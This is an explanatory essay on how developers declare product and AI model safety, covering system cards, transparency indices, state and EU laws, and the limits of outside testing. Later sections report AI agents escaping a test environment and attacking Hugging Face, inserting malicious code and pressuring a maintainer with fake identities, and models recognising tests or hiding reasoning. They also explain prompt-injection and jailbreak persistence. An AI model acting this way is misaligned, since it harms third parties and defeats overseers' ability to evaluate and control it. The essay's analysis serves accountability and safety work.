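In the European Union, manufacturers can declare many electrical goods safe themselves and sell them without an outside test. Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023) describes a 2022 study of such goods by the TIC Council, the international association of testing, inspection and certification companies. Intertek (2023) concluded from the study that the market was "still full of non-compliant self-declared CE-marked products" and that their number seemed to be rising. Nemko and Intertek both sell testing, and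 companies like them would gain business if the law required certification. The finding may still be true, but a buyer would want to know how the council chose the products.

Testing products chosen because they seem risky will also exaggerate the problem. LightingEurope (2025), an association of lighting manufacturers, sent mystery shoppers to online marketplaces and had an accredited laboratory test some of their purchases for safety. It used a "risk-based approach", so the results are better evidence about suspicious lamps than about lamps in general. In *Product safety baseline compliance research*, the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) noted a general lack of good national data on how many products comply. It commissioned laboratory tests of popular goods bought online and in shops, which should give a fairer picture than tests of products picked for risk.

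### A certified product built to pass the test

Third-party certification can fail too. The US government pays healthcare providers to use certified software for patient records. To get certified, a vendor had to attest that its product met the criteria and pass tests by an accredited independent body. The US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* describes the government's case against eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors. The company settled in 2017.

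One criterion required the software to retrieve any standard drug code from a complete database. According to the government, eClinicalWorks knew that the test used 16 codes and typed those 16 directly into the program. The software passed without the required retrieval function. The government also alleged that the software did not reliably record orders for diagnostic imaging or check for dangerous drug interactions.

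eClinicalWorks and some of its employees paid $155 million in a settlement that also covered allegations of kickbacks to customers. No court found anyone liable. The whistleblower who started the case, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, received about $30 million. For the next five years, the company had to pay an outside organization to review its software quality and report twice a year. It also had to tell customers promptly about safety problems.

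Cheating would have been much harder if the tester had picked codes at random from the full database. If the database held 10,000 codes, a program with only 16 would almost certainly fail a test of five. GAO noted a similar weakness in energy testing, where manufacturers could use computer controls to manipulate the results. An AI model that behaves differently during testing would create the same problem, even if its developer never intended to cheat.

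### Why some declarations were more accurate

Few people measure how much power a DVD player uses in standby, so quick discovery by buyers cannot explain the good results for ENERGY STAR electronics. But program officials told GAO that some companies test their competitors' products, and after rivals complained about LG's refrigerators, the Department of Energy eventually ordered the company to remove the label from some models. Libraries get less help from competitors' testing. The librarian who buys a database may never use screen-reading software, so a fault can go unnoticed until a blind student runs into it.

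A hospital is better placed than the library to catch errors about the main functions of a scanner or an archive, because it uses them within days. The error rate DeLancey found is therefore probably too high for the rows of a conformance statement that cover those functions. It may be more accurate for functions that nobody uses until something goes wrong.

A company must also know the facts to declare them accurately. A printer manufacturer can measure its own printer by a published method, while an app developer often has to repeat what another company says about the code it supplies. Stiffer penalties would give app developers a reason to investigate, but better information from their suppliers might prevent more errors.

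Regular sampling gives manufacturers a reason to be careful even when customers cannot see a fault. According to ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing of Products*, certifiers retest between 5% and 20% of models, the brand owner pays, and a model that fails loses the label. If a model has a 10% chance of being tested each year and stays on sale for three years, it has about a 27% chance of being tested at least once. If a test would certainly expose a false claim, making that claim is unprofitable when the loss from being caught is more than about 3.7 times the gain.

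Penalties work best when they fall on whoever made the claim. Haier, whose freezers may have used more energy than it had reported, agreed to repair them for free in customers' homes. DeLancey's library, by contrast, was legally liable for the products it linked to, so a vendor's false accessibility claim could harm the library more than the vendor.

The main arguments for self-declaration are speed and cost. GAO's imaginary refrigerator appeared on the ENERGY STAR website within 24 hours, and an honest manufacturer's product would have been listed just as quickly. After certification became compulsory, GAO interviewed 23 manufacturers and other participants in the program. Some complained about the rising cost, and some manufacturers were considering reducing their participation. The sample was too small to estimate how many would leave, but a voluntary scheme loses some of its value if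 good products drop out.

Sampling costs much less than testing everything. The inspector general's investigation cost $489,338, including staff time and purchases, or roughly $6,500 for each of the 75 models. At that rate, testing all 40,000 labelled models would have cost about $260 million, while testing 1,200 a year would cost about $8 million. A program could perhaps have kept self-declaration and relied on a sample of that size, with serious consequences for failure. ENERGY STAR expanded its sampling and introduced compulsory certification at about the same time, so its record cannot show how well sampling would have worked alone.

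## What do AI developers declare now, and what must they declare?

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a paper by IBM researchers, proposed a standard self-declaration document for each AI service. The researchers modelled it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, which manufacturers use in fields such as telecommunications and transport. Companies would fill it in voluntarily at first, using their own test results.

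### From FactSheets to system cards

A FactSheet would have five parts, in which the supplier would state what the service is for, how well it performs, what unintended harm it might do, how someone could attack or abuse it, and where its training data and models came from. The last part, which Arnold and colleagues call lineage, would let an auditor work out which version was running on a given day. Suppliers could add test results later but never remove them, and any change to the service would need a new version of the FactSheet.

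The paper includes a sample FactSheet for an invented fingerprint service that unlocks doors. The supplier names the public collection of fingerprints it used for testing. It reports that the lock turns away 6% of genuine users when set to admit at most 1% of impostors, and 12.4% when set to admit none. An outsider can check these claims by repeating the test through the same interface that customers use.

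The same imaginary supplier admits that the service works less well for children and manual labourers. But it gives a one-word answer, "Proprietary", to the question of how it monitors the service for declining performance. Arnold and colleagues list this as a valid answer. A company could easily use it to hide problems, though the reader can at least see that information has been withheld.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards soon after the first version of the IBM paper appeared. A model card describes one trained model, including its intended use and its performance under different conditions. A FactSheet describes the finished service, which may combine several models. A speech translation service, for example, might use one model to recognise the words, another to translate them and a third to speak the result. The difference matters for chatbots too, because a filter that blocks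 dangerous answers may be separate from the model, and a document about the model alone could leave it out.

Model cards became common, at least in name. IBM built factsheets into its software for managing AI, but they did not become the common format that Arnold and colleagues had hoped for. Frontier developers now publish system cards, which follow no common template. These are usually much longer than the original model cards and often also cover the safeguards around the model.

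The 2025 system cards for Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3 both report how the model responded to harmful requests, what some outside testers found, and whether the model might help someone make a biological weapon. But each company used its own set of harmful requests, so a higher score in one document does not mean that model is safer.

The companies' overall verdicts are even harder to compare. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the larger of the two Claude 4 models, under its AI Safety Level 3 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed the stronger safeguards. OpenAI concluded that o3 was below its "High" threshold in all three categories of severe risk that it tracked. These verdicts do not establish that o3 was less dangerous, because Anthropic's level specifies the safeguards a model must have, while OpenAI's threshold describes what a model can do, and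 the companies used different tests. Anthropic's card also has a chapter on the model's own possible welfare, which OpenAI's card lacks.

Neither system card has anything like the shared identifiers that let an engineer match the rows of two conformance statements.

### How much do developers disclose?

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, working outside the companies, have tried to supply a common list of questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a point for each one on which a company had disclosed enough information. (A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.) Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use.

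The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35.

Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, so they disclose information on largely the same subjects, but that information is not necessarily comparable. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, AI21 Labs and IBM published risk evaluations when they released their models, and of these four, only IBM published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the evaluations. IBM reported seven scores on a test called ATTAQ, where higher is better, including 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaking personal information. Another developer could run the same test and compare its scores with IBM's.

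No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on the test questions would have an unfair advantage, much as eClinicalWorks allegedly had in its certification test.

Stanford CRFM's web page for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score, which rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, fell 17 points in 2025. The drop is weak evidence that companies became more secretive, because most of the indicators changed. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were revised, and only nine were the same. Some of the revisions made points harder to earn. In 2024 a company could earn a point for clearly describing several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for.

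The set of companies also changed, which accounts for most of the 17-point fall. For the nine companies scored in both editions, the published changes average out to a fall of only five or six points. Some individual changes were much larger. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37.

Every company prepared its own report in 2024, but only seven did in 2025, and the researchers gathered information about the other six themselves. The reports that companies prepared scored about twice as high as the others, partly because companies used them to disclose things they had never published. Stanford CRFM adds that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. This drop is a better sign of declining openness than the average score.

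Some companies disclosed less than before on indicators that had not changed. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

The Index measures disclosure, not accuracy. Two researchers separately judged whether the information on each indicator was sufficient. They agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the rest by discussion, and the companies could then respond to the scores. The method has no step for testing whether a statement is true. For example, IBM got a point for disclosing that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, and would presumably have got the same point if the true figure had been $20 million. Clunie's survey of conformance statements had the same limitation.

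The researchers also had trouble finding what companies had published. For the six companies that did not submit a report, they searched by hand and separately used an AI agent. On average, the agent found relevant information the people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and the people found information the agent had missed on eight. The manual search took weeks of expert work, so an ordinary customer would probably miss much more. With a fixed template, the customer would know where to look.

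### What the laws require

Publishing a system card or a safety framework used to be voluntary. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have now passed laws that require declarations from developers, and leading companies have also made voluntary commitments to the White House. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the three state laws are very similar except for the audits in Illinois.

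| Arrangement | Who is covered | What they must declare or do | Who receives it | Maximum penalty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, report on each new model, risks from internal use, serious incidents | The public; the state's emergency office for the last two | $1 million per violation | No routine check; the attorney general can sue |
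| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | Much the same, plus a statement of ownership | The public and the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No required audit; the attorney general can sue |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | As in California | Much the same, plus a statement of ownership and an audit report | The public, the state's emergency agency and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | An independent auditor every year; the attorney general can sue |
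| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful models | Technical documentation and a summary of training data; for the most powerful models, a safety framework and model report | Mainly the EU's AI Office and business customers; the public gets the training summary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The AI Office |
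| White House commitments, from 2023 | The 16 companies that signed | Testing before release, including by outsiders; protection of models from theft; reports on what models can and cannot do | The public, for the reports | None | No routine check |

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a safety framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. With each new frontier model, a large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of third parties. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Only certain causes count, such as help with a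 biological weapon or a model that escapes human control.

A developer can put all this in a system card. The summaries are therefore the legal minimum for the system card of any frontier model that a large developer has released in California since January 2026. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but where possible it must describe and justify the redactions.

DICOM itself sets no penalty for a false conformance statement. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it can also fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. The ban exempts statements a developer made in good faith if they were reasonable under the circumstances, which should protect honest mistakes but perhaps not careless ones.

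The fines are small for companies above the $500 million revenue threshold, since the maximum of $1 million is at most 0.2% of their annual revenue. Amendments to the bill cut that maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. A false statement that brought in $5 million would still be profitable even if the state were certain to discover it, unless the company also lost customers or faced several fines. Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter report, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

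California does not require anyone to check the declarations. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, but the act does not require the office to test models or inspect records. The best evidence of a false statement may come from a developer's own staff, and the act protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general.

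An outsider may not be able to tell which models the act covers. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Wan and colleagues found that only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computation they used to train their flagship models. The developers thought to use the most computation were among the most secretive. The California Legislature seems to have foreseen this problem. By January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the act's definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

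New York overhauled its RAISE Act in 2026. The amended act closely follows California's definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison of the three states, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at another law firm write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that New York's law applies only to models with more than $100 million in computing costs and defines a catastrophe as harm to 100 people, but these figures appear to come from the act before its amendment. Both firms agree that New York does not require an audit.

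### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. From January 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the act, as well as any other material the auditor reasonably needs. The developer may require the auditor to read this material on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

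Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the change as a move from transparency to verification. This is partly right. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks and model reports, which is mainly a question of conformance. But the same section bans materially false statements, so a conscientious auditor would also have to consider accuracy.

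The section does not require the auditor to run any tests on the model. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran the biology test its framework called for without learning whether the reported score was correct. Much will depend on how auditors define the job, and few people have done it before. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

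Illinois also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". DICOM's working group on conformance has a similar project for DICOM statements. But the Illinois section on model reports does not specify common fields. If one developer's file had an entry called "biology uplift" and another's had one called "weapons risk level", a computer could read both files but would have no basis for comparing them. The state will prescribe the form of a separate annual disclosure statement, but that statement covers details such as the developer's name, offices and owners.

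### Europe and the White House

The EU's AI Act covers more companies than the state laws do but requires them to publish less. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must generally keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on their models. They must also publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The law presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

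A code of practice written by 13 independent experts offers one way to comply. (One of them, Rishi Bommasani, also leads the Transparency Index.) The code includes a standard documentation form that marks each item as being for the AI Office, national authorities or business customers. Signatories with the most powerful models also send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. The form is the closest match in these laws to the DICOM template. However, many vendors let anyone download their DICOM conformance statements from their websites, while the code only encourages companies to consider publishing their documentation.

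When Wan and colleagues wrote their paper, seven of the 13 companies they scored had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. These eight scored 11.2 points higher on average than the other five, but the researchers thought the code was too recent to have caused the difference. However, the code had already influenced what some companies wrote. Google, for example, added harmful manipulation, a risk named in the code, to its safety framework.

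Fines under the AI Act became possible in August 2026. A company with $10 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The AI Office can also demand access to a model and evaluate it, a power that SB 53 does not give any California agency.

The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Under President Biden, 16 companies made promises that included letting outsiders test their models before release and protecting the models from theft. Wan and colleagues cite a study that found less evidence of companies keeping the promise on theft than any other promise. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 had published nothing about it. In the 2025 Index, eight of the 13 companies described their protections, some for the first time because the researchers had asked.

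Promises like these could not replace the Illinois audit. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Illinois will let developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's rules only if that standard requires audits at least as strict as its own.

### Who should set the standard?

The main argument for disclosure is that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on California's law, makes this case. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Developers have much of the technical expertise, so California lets them design their own precautions and requires them to disclose the evidence. Legislators can then use that evidence to write better rules. Arnold and colleagues similarly warned in 2018 that compulsory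 outside checks could stifle a young industry if nobody yet knew which requirements mattered.

The history of the Transparency Index supports this argument. After two editions, the researchers replaced more than half of their indicators, partly because the old ones did not cover developments such as AI-generated training data and the protocols that AI agents use. A law with 100 fixed questions would have become outdated just as quickly and been much harder to amend.

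Developers set the standard by which others judge them, so they can set it low. California requires a framework to describe the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but does not say where those thresholds should be. Suppose one company promises not to release any model that gives a novice measurable help with a biological weapon, while another promises to "review appropriate safeguards". If both release such a model, the first has broken its framework and risks a fine, while the second can comply just by reviewing its safeguards. The fine therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

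Arnold and colleagues also warned that the choice of metrics and test conditions "should not be left to the discretion of the supplier", who might choose whatever made the service look good. They wanted common metrics, defined precisely enough for customers to repeat the tests, and thought this could avoid the need for compulsory third-party testing. The California Legislature said in its findings that reporting should be mandatory, standardized and objective. SB 53 makes reporting mandatory and lists the subjects to cover, but lets each developer choose the measurements.

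Singer and colleagues do not expect disclosure alone to be enough. Their approach depends on government bodies that can verify what companies report, and they write that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. They also call SB 53 a first step. That seems a fair defence of the act, but it means the public is relying mostly on the developers' word for now.

A DICOM vendor can choose not to support CT images, but if it claims to support them, the DICOM Standards Committee has already defined what support means. An AI developer has more freedom because it can largely decide both which tests to run and what counts as passing them.

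## Which claims about a frontier model can an outsider check?

Outsiders can check some of an AI developer's claims even though the developer chooses its own tests. Anyone with an account can test the easiest ones in a minute, but others depend on records that the company doesn't release. Most claims in system cards and safety frameworks fall into six kinds, shown here with invented examples.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would show it false | Who could find out |
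|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | The model accepts images and 500-page documents | A request within the stated limits that fails | Any customer |
| Benchmark score | The model scores 70% on a named test | A clearly different score under the same conditions | Anyone with the test, the set-up and enough money |
| Missing capability | The model cannot help a novice make a weapon | One convincing demonstration | Expert testers, often with special permission |
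| Safeguard | The model refuses dangerous requests | One dangerous request that it answers | Customers in part; testers with deeper access |
| Process | An outside laboratory tested the model before release | A denial from the laboratory, or a missing document | Careful readers in part; auditors and employees |
| Training | The developer used fewer than 10²⁶ operations | The developer's computing records | The developer, and anyone it or the law lets in |

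### What any customer can test

Other companies' software reaches a frontier model through an application programming interface (API). A customer can test basic claims about the API much as two DICOM machines compare SOP classes when they connect. If the developer says the model accepts images, the customer can send one. To test the context length (the amount of text the model can take in at once), the customer could put an invented fact near the start of a very long document and ask about it at the end. The API might accept the document but still return a wrong answer.

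It is harder to check which model is answering, because developers revise their models after release. ARC Prize, which runs reasoning tests for AI, lists two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in its table of scores, *Results*. On a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, the September version scored 72.9%, and an October version with "1017" added to its name scored 78.1%. Customers can tell these two apart by name, but this isn't always possible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones OpenAI launched.

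If the developer lets anyone download the model, an outsider can run a reference copy and compare its answers with those from the model a provider serves under the same name. A model's answers vary at random, so one difference doesn't prove that the models differ. Suppose the outsider prompts each model 100 times to name a colour, and the reference copy returns "blue" 70 times while the served model returns it 40 times. If the models were identical, the chance of a gap that large would be less than one in 10,000.

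The test would not reveal the cause, which might be a compressed copy, hidden instructions or a different setting. It also requires the reference copy, which outsiders don't have for the leading closed models. A customer of OpenAI or Anthropic might detect a change by saving some answers and repeating the questions a month later, but this can't show whether the model was ever the one described in the system card.

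### One model, two scores

A benchmark score is a number from a named test, but it is harder to check than it looks because it also depends on the software around the model, often called a harness.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of simple games with no instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. In November, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapted set-up and 70.3% with the standard one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both scores and similar gaps for other companies' models.

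ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about the model's September predecessor, explains the difference between the standard and adapted set-ups. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted set-up, the developer's own features also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
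|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's results page lists the 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming a set-up, but it is presumably the adapted score because the standard one is so much lower. Claude Fable 5.2 scores about 11 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard set-up and about two points lower in the adapted one, so each company could truthfully advertise that its model scored higher.

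To check a score, an outsider needs to know the reasoning setting as well as the name of the set-up. GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard set-up fell from 62.7% at the maximum reasoning setting to 17.5% at the low setting, then rose to 35.2% with reasoning switched off. In the adapted set-up, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. The two set-ups also produced their best scores at different reasoning settings, and the adapted score at the maximum setting was 98.6%.

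OpenAI had complained in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, about the standard harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI reported that two settings, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarize older material instead of cutting it off, tripled the model's scores. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores used no provider-specific settings so that the comparison would be fair. A buyer who will use OpenAI's software wants to know how the model performs with it, while someone comparing companies needs the same conditions for all of them. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

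Readers can still confuse scores from the two set-ups. The ARC-AGI-3 column on the results page shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but the July score comes from the standard set-up and the September score evidently from the adapted one. The opening of OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score without naming a set-up. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far, because the score on the standard set-up alone rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, so the newer model was much better at the games.

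Outsiders who want to repeat the test can find ARC Prize's testing code and 25 demonstration games online. The official scores come from a set of games that ARC Prize does not fully publish, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. A single run of GPT-6 Astra cost about $17,000 to $50,000. Most readers therefore have to rely on ARC Prize, but it is independent of OpenAI and describes its method, so these scores are verified claims.

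OpenAI's internal test results usually lack that kind of confirmation. According to the system card's change log, the company corrected Astra's scores on the health benchmark HealthBench 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the earlier tests. OpenAI deserves credit for the correction, but readers of the original card had no obvious way to spot the mistake.

### Why nobody can prove that a capability is missing

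Changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's July score of 7.8% without any change to the model. Anyone who saw the July score could have concluded that the model could barely play these games.

One demonstration is enough to refute any claim that a model lacks a capability, but a failed attempt shows only that the model did not succeed with those instructions, tools and level of effort. Someone may later find a method that works. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

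Outsiders may also be unable to run the test a claim requires. To check a claim that a model gives novices no useful help with a biological weapon, a tester would need expert supervision, volunteers and a safe substitute for the dangerous work. OpenAI writes that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so nearly all independent researchers would be unable to study it fully either.

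An incident can supply evidence that no outsider could safely have produced. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) asked whether the models had reached "critical", the highest cybersecurity level in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought they had, pointing out that they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several "zero-day" exploits (attacks on previously unknown flaws). OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific question.

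According to the Astra system card, a model at the critical level can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. One successful attack would refute the claim "this model cannot break into a protected system", but it would not settle whether the model could break into many systems or how well protected each one had to be. A developer that uses words like "many" and "well-protected" can therefore reject an apparent counterexample.

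In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the critical level. That rating is easier to believe than a claim that a model lacks an ability, because testers need to find the ability only once for each kind of system. The rating also required OpenAI to adopt costly protections, although it may have helped advertise the model's skill.

### What 300 clean trials can establish

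Claims about safeguards are also easier to disprove than to prove. If a developer writes that a model never explains how to make a certain poison, one such explanation proves the claim wrong. A long run of refusals is good evidence that failures are rare, and it is simple to calculate how rare.

Suppose the model fails on a fraction *p* of requests. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

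(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a model has no failures in 300 trials, its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. At a true rate of 0.5%, that chance would be 22%, so 300 trials cannot rule out a 0.5% failure rate. A service with that rate would fail about 5,000 times in a million such requests.

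The rule helps with one of OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. Without OpenAI's production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra "in 0% of cases". The announcement does not give the number of trials alongside these percentages. Zero failures in 30 trials would be compatible with a true rate of almost 10%, and zero in 3,000 with at most about 0.1%. Either rate would be a great improvement on 48%, but the difference would matter greatly to a company that planned to run the model a thousand times a day.

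OpenAI added a similar caution to the system card six days after release, saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The result also applies to only one version. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, reports that by late September the company had held back a newer Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorization. Its predecessor had scored zero, the best possible score, on much the same behaviour.

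### Someone who is looking for the failure

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and resemble the requests the model will receive in use. It works fairly well for accidental failures, but an attacker does not pick requests at random.

Suppose a safeguard fails on one wording in 100,000. A tester who tries 300 random wordings has a 99.7% chance of finding nothing wrong. An attacker can keep trying, using each refusal to adjust the wording. Once the attacker finds a wording that works, they can reuse it or post it online, and the safeguard will then fail almost every time for anyone who uses that wording.

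Persistence matters even if the attacker learns nothing between attempts. OpenAI tests its models against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to take control of an AI agent that reads it. The system card reports that the model withstood 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. If each attempt were independent, the attacker's chance of at least one success would grow like this:

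| Number of attempts | Model withstands 96.23% | Model withstands 99.79% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 32% | 2% |
| 100 | 98% | 19% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 88% |

The improvement is valuable because it makes a single attack about 18 times less likely to work. But "99.79%" would give a false sense of security to anyone facing an attacker who keeps trying. OpenAI uses a more suitable measure for some of its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). An automated attacker adapts over several turns, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt in a given budget.

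OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, but customers reach the model through extra filters. They usually can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter, so they can't reproduce the published figure. They can still check whether the whole service is safe, which matters more for users.

The service may also treat the tester differently from other users. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk, and another safeguard combines warning signs from several conversations. A tester who sends 300 dangerous requests from one account may therefore be refused more often by the end than at the start, so the trials would not be independent. The clean record would then be weak evidence of how the service responds to an attacker who sends one request from a new account.

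Outside testers with the developer's cooperation can avoid some of these difficulties. They typically produce a list of weaknesses for the developer to repair. OpenAI describes a program of internal and external jailbreak testing, and it checks Astra against the jailbreaks that testers found in earlier rounds. Those jailbreaks show that the earlier safeguards sometimes failed. Since no amount of testing can show that a model is unbreakable, a useful result would state how much skill and time the testers needed to get past its safeguards.

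### When the model recognizes the test

Even a skilled, independent tester has trouble assessing a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real opportunities, but it recognizes nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see a failure rate of 1%. If the model recognized every test, they would see no failures, however many trials they ran. The rule of three would still give a correct upper limit on the failure rate in tests, but not in real use.

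*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested whether four models would try to sabotage safety research when given the role of research assistant at an AI company. The researchers confirmed no sabotage but found that models could distinguish the test scenarios from real use. UK AISI calls the evidence encouraging, but warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this.

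The institute faced the same problem after a test went wrong in the summer of 2026. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that AI agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The tests used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in configurations that the companies do not sell.

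In October 2026, the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a paper for which researchers replayed the scenario with Claude models. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested. Anthropic may have made its models safer, or the models may have become better at recognizing tests. The institute is independent of Anthropic and had far more access than a customer, but it cannot distinguish between these explanations by counting attacks.

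A model that has been told it is in a test can also do real damage. Anthropic reports four incidents in cybersecurity tests built by one of its partners. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then scanned its records for similar cases, used Claude to review 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no others as severe. An outsider could not repeat that search without the transcripts.

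Testers often check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for signs that it recognizes a test. OpenAI, for example, counts how often Astra reasons there about how someone will grade or monitor it. But the company found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information. The count could therefore fall because the model thinks less about tests or because it writes fewer of those thoughts down. OpenAI revised the system card to stress that the count measures only what the model writes.

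### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

Outsiders can sometimes check claims about process without using the model. If a developer names an outside tester, a reader can look for the tester's own account. ARC Prize, for example, published its results on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A reader can also compare what a developer promised with what it later published. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California law on the basis of such a comparison.

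OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 as the safety framework that California requires. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The company describes risk tiers from 1 to 3 for judging how dangerous a model is in a category.

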